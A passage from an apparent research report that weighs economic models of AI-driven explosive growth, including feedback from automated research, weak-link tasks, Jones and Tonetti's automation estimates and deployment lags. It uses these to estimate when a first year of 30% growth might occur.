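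This may be too optimistic. The $15,000 covers only a worker's brain, not a robot body. The calculation also assumes that capital wears out at much less than 30% a year. If chips and robots last about five years, *δ* is about 0.2, and 30% growth at a saving rate of 20% would require *v* to be 0.4. An economy with such cheap workers would also put about 70% of its capital into them, leaving each with around $6,400 of other equipment, compared with more than $420,000 for an American worker in the paper's data. Even a large number of brilliant workers might not produce very much with so little equipment. Under the formula they would, because it lets labour make up for missing equipment without limit.

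Erdil and Besiroglu also show that delays of a few years between investing and getting a working AI barely reduce the eventual growth rate. Such delays therefore need not rule out 30% growth, but they could still push the first year of it from the late 2030s into the 2040s.

### A single surge

The growth formula describes a rate that an economy could sustain, but this report's question requires only one year of 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid automation over a short period could increase output dramatically even if growth later slowed.

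In their model, labour has an exponent of 0.7. If nothing else changes, output rises by 30% when the effective workforce rises by

$$1.3^{1/0.7} - 1 \approx 45\%.$$

For the United States that means adding the equivalent of 75 million workers in one year, which would cost about $1.1 trillion at $15,000 each. For the world it means about 1.7 billion workers and $25 trillion, or roughly a fifth of world output. These figures again leave out the cost of robot bodies, and firms would have to find useful work for all the new workers within the year. Still, a single year of 30% growth is easier to reach than sustained growth at that rate. Needing only one such year also favours an early spike over a late one if AI becomes capable of many jobs at about the same time. If AI took over one occupation after another for 20 years, output could rise by the same total without growing 30% in any single year.

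### Adding research

Better technology raises the output of every machine at once, because any number of people can use the same idea. But new ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Using their work, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that for the US economy as a whole, 1% more research effort eventually raises technology by only about 0.32%.

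Growth accelerates if reinvesting each gain in output produces a larger gain. Suppose output rises by 1%, and spending on capital and research also rises by 1%. Let *β* be the percentage by which the extra capital then raises output, and *r* the percentage by which the extra research does. If *β* + *r* is more than 1, the original 1% leads to a further gain of more than 1%, which leads to a larger one, whereas if the sum is less than 1, each gain is smaller than the last.

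*β* is about 0.33 when people still do the production and about 1 when machines do it. Research adds its 0.32 only if machines can do the research, since otherwise the number of researchers can't keep growing with output.

| What machines can do | *β* | *r* | Sum | Effect of reinvesting gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | Dies out |
| Research only | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.65 | Dies out more slowly |
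| Production only | 1 | 0 | 1 | Keeps growth constant |
| Both | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | Makes growth accelerate |

This is a simple version of the main result in Trammell and Korinek's review. Across many models, automating production raises growth dramatically as long as machines can copy themselves reasonably fast. If humans still do the research, growth also accelerates, because each machine gradually gets better at making machines. Automating research as well makes growth accelerate sooner. The effects of automating research alone are more uncertain: growth gets faster if a huge number of automated researchers can usefully work at once, but otherwise it may stay bounded. So an AI that can do research but can't do most other work is a weaker reason to expect 30% growth than its intelligence might suggest.

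Natural resources make little difference here. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%, which lowers *β* to about 0.95 and leaves the sum at 1.27. If technology instead improves at a steady rate regardless of investment, long-run growth is that rate divided by the share of land and other resources. With a 5% share, improvement of 1.5% a year would eventually produce growth of 30%. But starting from *s* = 0.3, *v* = 3 and *δ* = 0.05, growth would take about a century to reach 20%.

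Even if growth accelerates, it can take decades to reach 30%. Suppose machines can do both production and research, and technology initially improves by 1% a year. Research spending rises with output, and ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated. With a saving rate (*s*) of 0.3 and a capital-output ratio (*v*) of 3, growth starts at about 6%, reaches 10% after about 20 years and passes 30% after about 40. If the saving rate is 0.5, growth starts at about 13% and passes 30% after about 18 years. If *v* is also lowered to 1.4, growth starts above 30%. Forecasters can therefore infer very little about the decade from the prediction that growth will accelerate unless they also estimate how productive capital will be soon after automation.

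Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even". Their threshold for explosive growth is also 30% a year. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and find that none decisively rules it out. They also think the theory behind the forecast has a decent record, since it fits both how growth accelerated when food supplies limited population and how it slowed as population growth fell in the twentieth century. But they warn that the theory has never been tested on an economy with automated workers. Their even odds cover all the years to 2100, so the late 2030s and the 2040s together should get less than 50% on their 2023 estimate.

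### Loops between technologies

A figure like 0.32 for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. AI software has improved far faster than most technologies, and better software can help design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

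Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain the condition with a table of numbers *M*, in which each entry gives the percentage by which yearly progress in one technology or input rises when another improves by 1%. Take two technologies, such as software and chips, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither can sustain an acceleration on its own, because making it 1% better raises its yearly progress by only 0.8%. But if both get 1% better, yearly progress in each rises by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%. Because this is more than the 1% improvement, the growth rate goes up. For larger tables, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of *M*, which is 1.1 here, exceeds one. The economic loop fits into the same table as extra rows and columns for things money can buy, such as chips.

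Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Infinite output is impossible, but the result indicates how strong the feedback is. It holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as their automation advances fast enough.

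The six years start when software research is automated. If the process took all six, automation in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher, would lead to a singularity in 2033. Automation between 2029 and 2033 would lead to one in the late 2030s, and automation between 2034 and 2043 to one in the 2040s.

Output growth passes 30% before the singularity, but perhaps not long before. In the simplest kind of explosion, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. If growth is 3% six years before the singularity, it is 6% three years before and reaches 30% only about seven months before. The economy would look almost normal for most of the six years. The actual path could look quite different, especially if building chips and power plants takes longer than the model allows, but the simple case is a reason not to expect much warning from GDP.

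### Epoch AI's GATE model

Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts with automated research, while the model in *GATE* (2025), published by Epoch AI, starts earlier, with investment in chips. It has three parts. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of AI workers available for them. The third calculates output from AI workers, people and capital, and some of that output pays for more AI. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that maximise the value of present and future consumption.

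Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth takes off. On the model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do about 50–70%. If so, a spike could come well before the capability date. But AI that can only do remote work probably wouldn't be enough. Remote work accounts for about 46% of American wages, so if tasks are weighted by wages, it falls just short of the 50–70% range, and some physical work would have to be automated too.

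The model's default dates are clearly wrong. It predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The dates are wrong partly because the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Even the Stargate data-centre project, announced by OpenAI and its partners, was a commitment of only $500 billion over several years.

Three added assumptions make the model less extreme. The first is that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. The second is that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. The third is that workers who lose their jobs to AI never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as high as in the best years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive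 around full automation. The first two assumptions alone reduce investment in 2025 from 24% of output to about 15%, which is still far more than anyone was spending.

The projected date of the first year of 30% growth probably depends most on assumptions about how much effective compute full automation requires and how fast the supply grows. Training compute has grown about four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made it about three times as effective each year, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. At that pace, a requirement a thousand times larger delays full automation by less than three years. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same increase would delay it by more than six years. Published estimates of the requirement differ by much more than a thousandfold, so uncertainty about the requirement alone could move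 the first year of 30% growth from one decade to the next.

Another setting controls how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. Potlogea and Ho find that growth usually still accelerates greatly when this setting is much stricter than their default. They acknowledge that the model leaves out robotics and the time firms take to adopt new technology, both of which would delay the spike. It also leaves out general improvements in productivity and the possibility that AI software improves rapidly on a fixed supply of chips, both of which would bring the spike forward. These omissions can't be assumed to cancel out.

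### Dividing research among many AIs

In most models of automated research, adding researchers always speeds up progress. Each additional researcher contributes less than the last, but enough of them can make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit to this speed. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times.

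A second identical factory doubles robot output, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results. Some AI experiments also consist of computations that must run in sequence. More chips let researchers run more of these experiments at once, but don't make each one finish sooner.

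Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual model, which includes anything that helps more researchers work at once, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel. Suppose the limit is the number of researchers who can usefully work together. If that number grows by 50% in a year, effective research grows by 50%, even if the number of AI researchers grows tenfold.

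Growth after automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

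Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. AI researchers have some advantages over human ones, since they can share code and experimental records directly and new copies need no training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-off jump in how many can work together. He also thinks AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent or more varied in its thinking, and that automating research will still probably cause a technological explosion. But he says none of the models that economists and AI forecasters had used included a limit on how many researchers can work together. That makes the six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulation look too short, though nobody can yet reliably say by how much.

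### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already improving itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They measure AI with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{gain in research effort per point} \times 6.5 > 1.$$

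The 6.5 comes from how the index rises with computing power, and it means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The return to research is set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress would then keep accelerating on its own if each additional point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives

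$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers don't raise total research effort by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

Even if the loop is below the threshold, AI could eventually make progress more than twice as fast as it would otherwise be, without any explosion. At 9%, each point of progress leads to about 0.56 of another point, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 points. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself.

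However, the result is sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%. A gain of 9% would exceed that. Recent gains could also be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be about 17% per point, measured in the same way as the threshold. But if AI had only doubled research effort, the gain would be about 4%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

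Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The feedback is probably too weak now, but we can't conclude that it will still be too weak in 2030.

If progress did start to accelerate, it might not last, because AI could quickly improve some algorithms and leave others as they are. If two necessary steps each account for half of a model's computation, even eliminating the computation for one only doubles total efficiency. Easy improvements can bring impressive gains for a while and then run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help to pick apples, after several prominent researchers observed that AI's independent contributions so far have been low-hanging fruit.

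An acceleration might also be confined to narrow abilities, such as optimising code, that are useful for AI research but add little to the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities. A narrow acceleration would resemble a more extreme version of 2026, with rapid advances in mathematics and programming and fairly ordinary growth elsewhere. The narrow abilities could still lead to broader ones, for example if AI discovered algorithms that learn new jobs from very few examples.

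Their calculation leaves out the loop in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips, because they expect it to be slower. That loop can work even if AI can't improve itself on a fixed supply of computing power. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue can keep paying for more of it as AI gets better at ordinary work. A weak research loop therefore mainly reduces the chance of a growth spike within a few years of automated AI research. It has much less effect on the chance of a spike in the 2040s caused by cheap machine workers building more machines.

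## How tasks that resist automation limit growth

If AI made architects' drawings free, people would get better drawings but few extra houses, because somebody would still have to dig the foundations, lay the bricks and connect the water. Economists call such tasks *weak links*. Output depends on them and they improve slowly, so they limit the gain from improving everything else. The idea that cheap machine workers will build more machine workers assumes that no weak links are left. Many economists who expect AI to become very capable think some will remain for decades.

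### The gain from making some tasks free

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. A standard way to combine tasks into output *Y* is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $y_i$ is the amount of task *i* that gets done and $\alpha_i$ is its importance. If σ is above one, an enormous amount of one task can stand in for the others. If σ is below one, the exponent on each $y_i$ is negative, so a task done in unlimited quantity adds nothing to the sum, and output stays finite because of the other tasks. As σ approaches zero, the scarcest task alone determines output.

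To find out how much output rises when some tasks become free, it is easier to work with costs. Let $c_i$ be the cost of task *i* relative to its cost today, so every $c_i$ starts at 1, and let $s_i$ be the task's share of total spending. The lowest cost of producing one unit of output is

$$P = \left(\sum_i s_i\, c_i^{1-\sigma}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)},$$

which is 1 today. If tasks with a combined share *s* become free, their terms vanish and the rest add up to 1 − *s*. The same workers and machines can then produce

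$$\frac{1}{P} = (1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times as much as before.

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making all software free would multiply output by 0.98<sup>−2</sup>, a gain of 4%. If tasks that make up a third of all costs became free, output would be (2/3)<sup>−2</sup> = 2.25 times as high. The economy would get this gain only once. Spread over three years, it would mean growth of 31% a year, and over ten years, 8% a year.

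Two economists at Stanford, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate much smaller gains for the same two cases. They hold the output of all other tasks fixed, which amounts to assuming that the workers and machines no longer needed for the free tasks do nothing afterwards. This changes the exponent from 1/(1 − σ) to σ/(1 − σ). The difference is larger than one might expect:

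| Tasks made free | σ | Gain if freed inputs stay idle | Gain if they all move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.3 | 1% | 3% |
| One third of costs | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| One third of costs | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Half of costs | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

The last row matches a figure in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises an article by Charles Jones (of Jones and Tonetti). It reports that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, taken to be half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same result with σ = 0.2 if everyone displaced stays idle. If they could all do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, output would more than double. A redundant accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but might in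 a few years. The actual increase must therefore lie between the two columns, and closer to the right-hand one the longer people have to adjust.

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks that AI might take over. Jones and Tonetti infer it from research on how easily machines replace workers in general, where typical elasticities run from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of that replacement happens because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower, and they settle on 0.3. They also note that the share of US business income earned by computers rose to about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly cheaper. If σ were above one, the share should have grown.

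The computer evidence applies well to machines with a fairly fixed set of uses. AI adds new uses, which pushes up its share of the economy, so the pattern of the past 25 years may not hold for the next 25. Still, the evidence suggests that a technology can improve hugely without taking over a much larger part of the economy.

### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti also ask how much of past American growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. No statistical office records which tasks machines have taken over and when, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool make long lists of essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, how far machines did them. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each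 year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Among the sectors studied, this rate was highest in computers and electronics, at 4.2%.

The switch to a machine adds almost nothing to productivity at the moment it happens, because a firm switches when the machine first becomes as cheap as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker doesn't. In private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Growth in total factor productivity is then the improvement common to all tasks plus the machines' advantage, weighted by capital's share of income:

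$$-0.1\% + 0.35 \times 3.6\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

Nearly all of the growth came from machines getting better at tasks they had already taken over, but it also depended on their taking over new ones. If machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have been lost. They would have become much better at a third of the work, but the remaining two-thirds would have limited overall growth.

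Conversable Economist stresses that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification and antibiotics arrived and computers improved 100-million-fold. A possible explanation is that machines take over new tasks slowly, which can keep growth slow and steady despite very fast progress at some tasks.

The weakest part is the count of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and the argument that automation drove growth would lose most of its support. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

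### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Some output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output again. In the model, the economy invests 20% of its output, the population grows by 1% a year, and people get better at their remaining tasks by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose "via introspection".

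The model has a slow version and a fast one. In the slow version, machines keep improving relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in private business. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve at the computer sector's rate of 9.5 points a year. Each version has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The third is the baseline.

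With slow automation, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, growth looks the same whether or not machines can eventually do everything. After that, it explodes if they can and falls towards 0.5% if people still have to do some tasks. In the baseline, it rises slowly towards 19% a year.

That 19% is fragile. It comes from the formula

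$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi},$$

where *n* is population growth and Φ measures how strongly each round of ideas and output feeds the next. With *n* = 1% and Φ = 0.95, *g* is 19%. With Φ = 0.97, it would be 32%, and at 1 or above, growth explodes. In Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*, σ was 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ came out at 1.40, and a rough formula put infinite income 178 years away. For the late 2030s and the 2040s, it makes no difference which of these is right.

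In the fast version, growth is 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Growth is higher in newer simulations, at 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040. Jones (2026) presented these at Stanford in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, under the label "Moore's Law Everywhere".

Neither set of results includes the year in which growth passes 30%, but it can be estimated roughly. If growth is again inversely proportional to the time remaining before an explosion in 2060, 9.6% growth in 2040 implies 30% around 2053. In the May simulations, income rises from 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 to 23.5 times in about 2050, so growth averages about 24% a year. If growth rises steadily from 13% at the start of that decade, it passes 30% around 2048.

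| Speed of automation | Growth in 2040 | First year above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, some tasks stay human | just over 2% | never |
| Slow, baseline | just over 2% | never (long-run growth 19%) |
| Slow, machines do everything | just over 2% | after about 2100 |
| Fast, March 2026 version | 9.6% | about 2053 |
| Fast, May 2026 version | 13.0% | about 2048 |

The two dates for the fast version apply only if the tasks left to humans vanish or keep shrinking towards zero. All the growth rates are per person, so total output grows about one percentage point faster.

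None of the paths reaches 30% in the late 2030s. Two versions of the model, about a month apart, put the fast path's growth spike on opposite sides of 2050, so any single year it gives deserves little weight. Even so, if the whole economy automated as quickly as the fastest sector in the historical data, a growth spike would be much likelier in the 2040s than in the late 2030s.

Jones still thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he argues in his paper of the same title that the big gains will come late, because faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links.

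### Anthropic's scenarios to 2030

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes a much faster scenario. The paper, published by Anthropic's research institute in September 2026, models the US economy until 2030. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. They also set how easily workers change occupation and how quickly wages adjust. The model calculates GDP, wages and unemployment from these choices.

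GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so we can't tell from ordinary growth figures for 2026 which one we are in.

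Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They chose inputs to cover the range of published predictions, from those of economists who expect very little to those in *AI 2027*, and used the model to calculate what each set would mean for the economy. The model contains no evidence about which set is right, so the paper doesn't support quoting the 15% as Anthropic's forecast or giving each scenario a one-in-three chance. The median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults came closest to the substantial scenario, but the survey measured public opinion.

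The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, which could make growth much faster. It stops in 2030 mainly because it omits that progress in robotics. Research speeds up somewhat in the model, but physical tasks limit it. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say the true effect is probably larger.

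If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and cognitive work accounts for a third of all costs, as Jones and Tonetti assume, making all cognitive work free would multiply output by at most 2.25. The extreme scenario achieves a factor of 1.32 of that gain by 2030, leaving a factor of about 1.7, which is equivalent to two years of 30% growth. For growth to rise from 15% in 2030 to 30% through cognitive automation alone, AI would therefore have to take over most of the remaining half of cognitive work within about two years, and the displaced workers would have to find useful physical jobs almost immediately. Growth would then reach 30% in the early 2030s. If automation took longer, growth would fade as less cognitive work remained to automate, and 30% growth would have to wait for robots.

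In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages in 2030 are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. Electricians and care workers would have become the weak links, and the rising cost of employing them would make it lucrative to build robots that can do their work.

### Weak links in research

Research also consists of many tasks. An AI might work out which protein a cancer depends on and propose a drug that blocks it, but somebody still has to make the compound and test it in cells, then in animals, then in patients. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can spend its fixed budget on people or machines for each task. The paper takes up a suggestion, from an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, that economists should study "the marginal returns to intelligence".

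In Benjamin Jones's model, improving AI by 1% speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on machines. That share shrinks as the machines get better, because σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. Suppose AI can do the tasks that take half of a laboratory's budget, and σ is 0.5. Research then goes 2.3 times as fast if AI becomes ten times as good at those tasks, 3.3 times as fast if it becomes a hundred times as good, and 4 times as fast if it becomes infinitely good. Beyond a certain point, a laboratory gains far more from AI that can do another task than from AI that is better at the tasks it already does.

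If technology has been improving by 1% a year, making research four times as fast raises that to only 4% at first. To make research thirty times as fast, AI would have to take over tasks that account for about 82% of research costs, even if it did them for free. And even if research speeds up in some industries, the industries where it remains slow hold back the whole economy, which Benjamin Jones calls a double bottleneck. The innovation-network model, in which progress in one sector speeds up research in others, can still produce explosive growth, but only if the research tasks that are hard to automate keep getting automated too.

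The shares differ a lot between fields. Mathematics and software need little besides thought and computing power, which may be why AI has advanced fastest there. In drug development, clinical trials alone take years, and a smarter drug designer can shorten them only indirectly, by proposing drugs that are more likely to work. These limits make a growth spike from automated research alone look unlikely, but they matter less if robots can also run the experiments.

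### Coey on why the two camps talk past each other

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks Jones and Tonetti's work will become a standard reference on past automation but won't persuade anyone who expects rapid AI-driven growth. He was responding to an earlier version of their paper, in which output in 2040 was only 4% higher than it would have been without acceleration. He objects that the model contains nothing specific to AI. A growth economist could have written it ten years ago, but optimists expect fast growth because of what has happened since.

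One of the changes he proposes is to let researchers aim at the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas in reality the tasks most worth automating are those that hold output back. This is a fair point, but the same incentive existed throughout the period Jones and Tonetti studied, and the pace of automation still stayed near 2% a year and slowed slightly after 2000. Directed research can't explain why automation would speed up unless AI also makes the difficult tasks easier to automate.

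Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. This probably changes the model less than it seems to, because its machines can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do. Digital workers would amount to a new kind of machine that improves faster and spreads to more tasks, so they would greatly speed up growth in the model but hardly change how it explains growth.

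His idea that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together is a stronger objection to the pessimistic results. A nurse with an AI assistant may look after more patients, even if no machine can replace her. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people improve at their remaining tasks by half a percent a year, and if some tasks are never automated, that rate determines the whole economy's long-run growth. If AI tools raised it to 5%, long-run growth would also be 5%, so helping human workers can ease the bottlenecks without bringing growth close to 30%.

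Coey also asks whether numbers estimated from the past forty years or more still apply. The fast version of the model partly addresses this by allowing a break from the economy's history, but only up to the pace of one unusual sector. Coey concedes that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model with them.

### Is it σ, the pace, or the last human tasks?

The blogger Peter McCluskey heard Jones speak in 2026 and thought that they disagreed mostly about robots. In his response, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), he predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. He expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and reads Jones's slow version as implying that they will arrive in the 2040s or later. He argues that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, though energy and other physical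 limits will still constrain growth at a much higher level.

McCluskey says that Jones's model should produce his own forecast if one puts in his assumptions, but he doesn't do the calculation. A rough version is possible. In Jones and Tonetti's equations, as long as capital's share of income stays steady, output per person grows at about

$$g \approx 0.5\% + \frac{x}{1-\sigma},$$

where *x* is the rate at which machines take over the tasks that people still do. Growth of 30% in a year is a continuous rate of about 26%. The table gives the *x* this requires for three values of σ that economists have used, and how long it would take at that pace to go from 19% of tasks being human, as in 2023, to 3%.

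| σ | Pace needed for 30% growth | Time to go from 19% to 3% human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% a year | 9 years |
| 0.3 | 18% a year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 13% a year | 14 years |

At the historical pace of 1.7% a year, the same change would take more than a century, and at the computer sector's 4.2% it would take 44 years.

A spike needs a pace ten times the historical one, and the choice of σ changes that requirement by a factor of only about 1.6. The drafts of the model also suggest that pace matters more than σ. When Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3 and refitted the rest of the model, the slow path's gain in 2060 fell from 19% to 13%. When they switched from the slow speed to the fast one, income became infinite before 2060. If σ were above one, weak links would disappear. Korinek and colleagues note that some estimates for occupations are that high, but most of the evidence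 puts σ below one.

Whether any task stays human forever matters even less for a single year of 30% growth, although it determines growth in the very long run. Suppose 3% of tasks always need people and machines become infinitely good at everything else. With σ = 0.3, the same equations imply that income per person could still rise about eighteenfold from its 2023 level, as everyone moved into the remaining 3% of tasks. That is enough for eleven years of growth at 30%, so a few permanently human jobs would not by themselves prevent one such year, though the rise would have to happen fast.

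So McCluskey is right that most of the disagreement is about the pace of automation. His case for capable robots by 2030 is less convincing. He expects progress in physical work to be as rapid as in METR's measurements of the tasks AI can complete, which cover mostly software, and he also relies on demonstrations of dexterous robots. But in 2025 robots still failed at most simulated household chores and were a long way from being able to rewire a house. His forecast could still hold if robots capable of such work came in 2035 instead, because that would leave five years to reach 30% growth by 2040.

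A single year of 30% growth doesn't require the whole transition either. At σ = 0.3, machines would have to take over about a sixth of people's remaining tasks in that year, or 3% of all tasks in the economy. Over the past seventy years, they have taken over about a sixtieth of the remaining tasks each year. The economy would also need enough machines to do the new work. Otherwise it would spread its existing machines too thinly, and growth would be lower than the formula predicts.

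No sector in Jones and Tonetti's data has come close to that pace, so a spike in the late 2030s requires a considerably sharper break with history than the one in their fast version. The data end in 2017 for computers and software and in 2023 for private business as a whole, which is too early to show whether such a break has begun. Labour's share of income, which people often watch for signs of automation, would be an unreliable guide. It falls by a quarter by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but in the baseline of Jones and Tonetti's fast version it barely moves while growth explodes. A new count of automated tasks for the years since 2023, with people checking ChatGPT's answers, would help date a spike much more than a better estimate of σ would.

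## How long organisations take to put capable AI to use

A growth spike requires machines to take over about a sixth of people's remaining tasks in a single year. But firms may not give a task to machines until years after the machines become able to do it. A company whose AI could keep its accounts still has to find out how often the AI makes mistakes, give it access to the company's records, and decide what the accountants will do instead. This kind of work accounts for much of the deployment lag. The rest is the time needed to build enough chips, power plants and robots.

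### From a capable system to higher output

An employee can often try out an AI in an afternoon, but learning to get much out of it takes months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output within a year with the help of AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are batches of code submitted for approval, and didn't limit how much AI anyone could use. When developers started using AI, they submitted only about 12% more pull requests. The gain grew as they used it more, and the company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests, up from 21 a month in early 2025. Part of that rise may have had other causes, and the paper's cautious estimate is that AI raised output by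 46%.

To check whether an AI is reliable, a firm has to wait for results and have someone who can tell good ones from bad. To be 95% sure that the AI makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in a thousand, the firm needs to see about 3,000 cases in a row without one. An accounts department might process that many invoices in a week, but a company that hires 100 people a year would need 30 years to check 3,000 hiring decisions.

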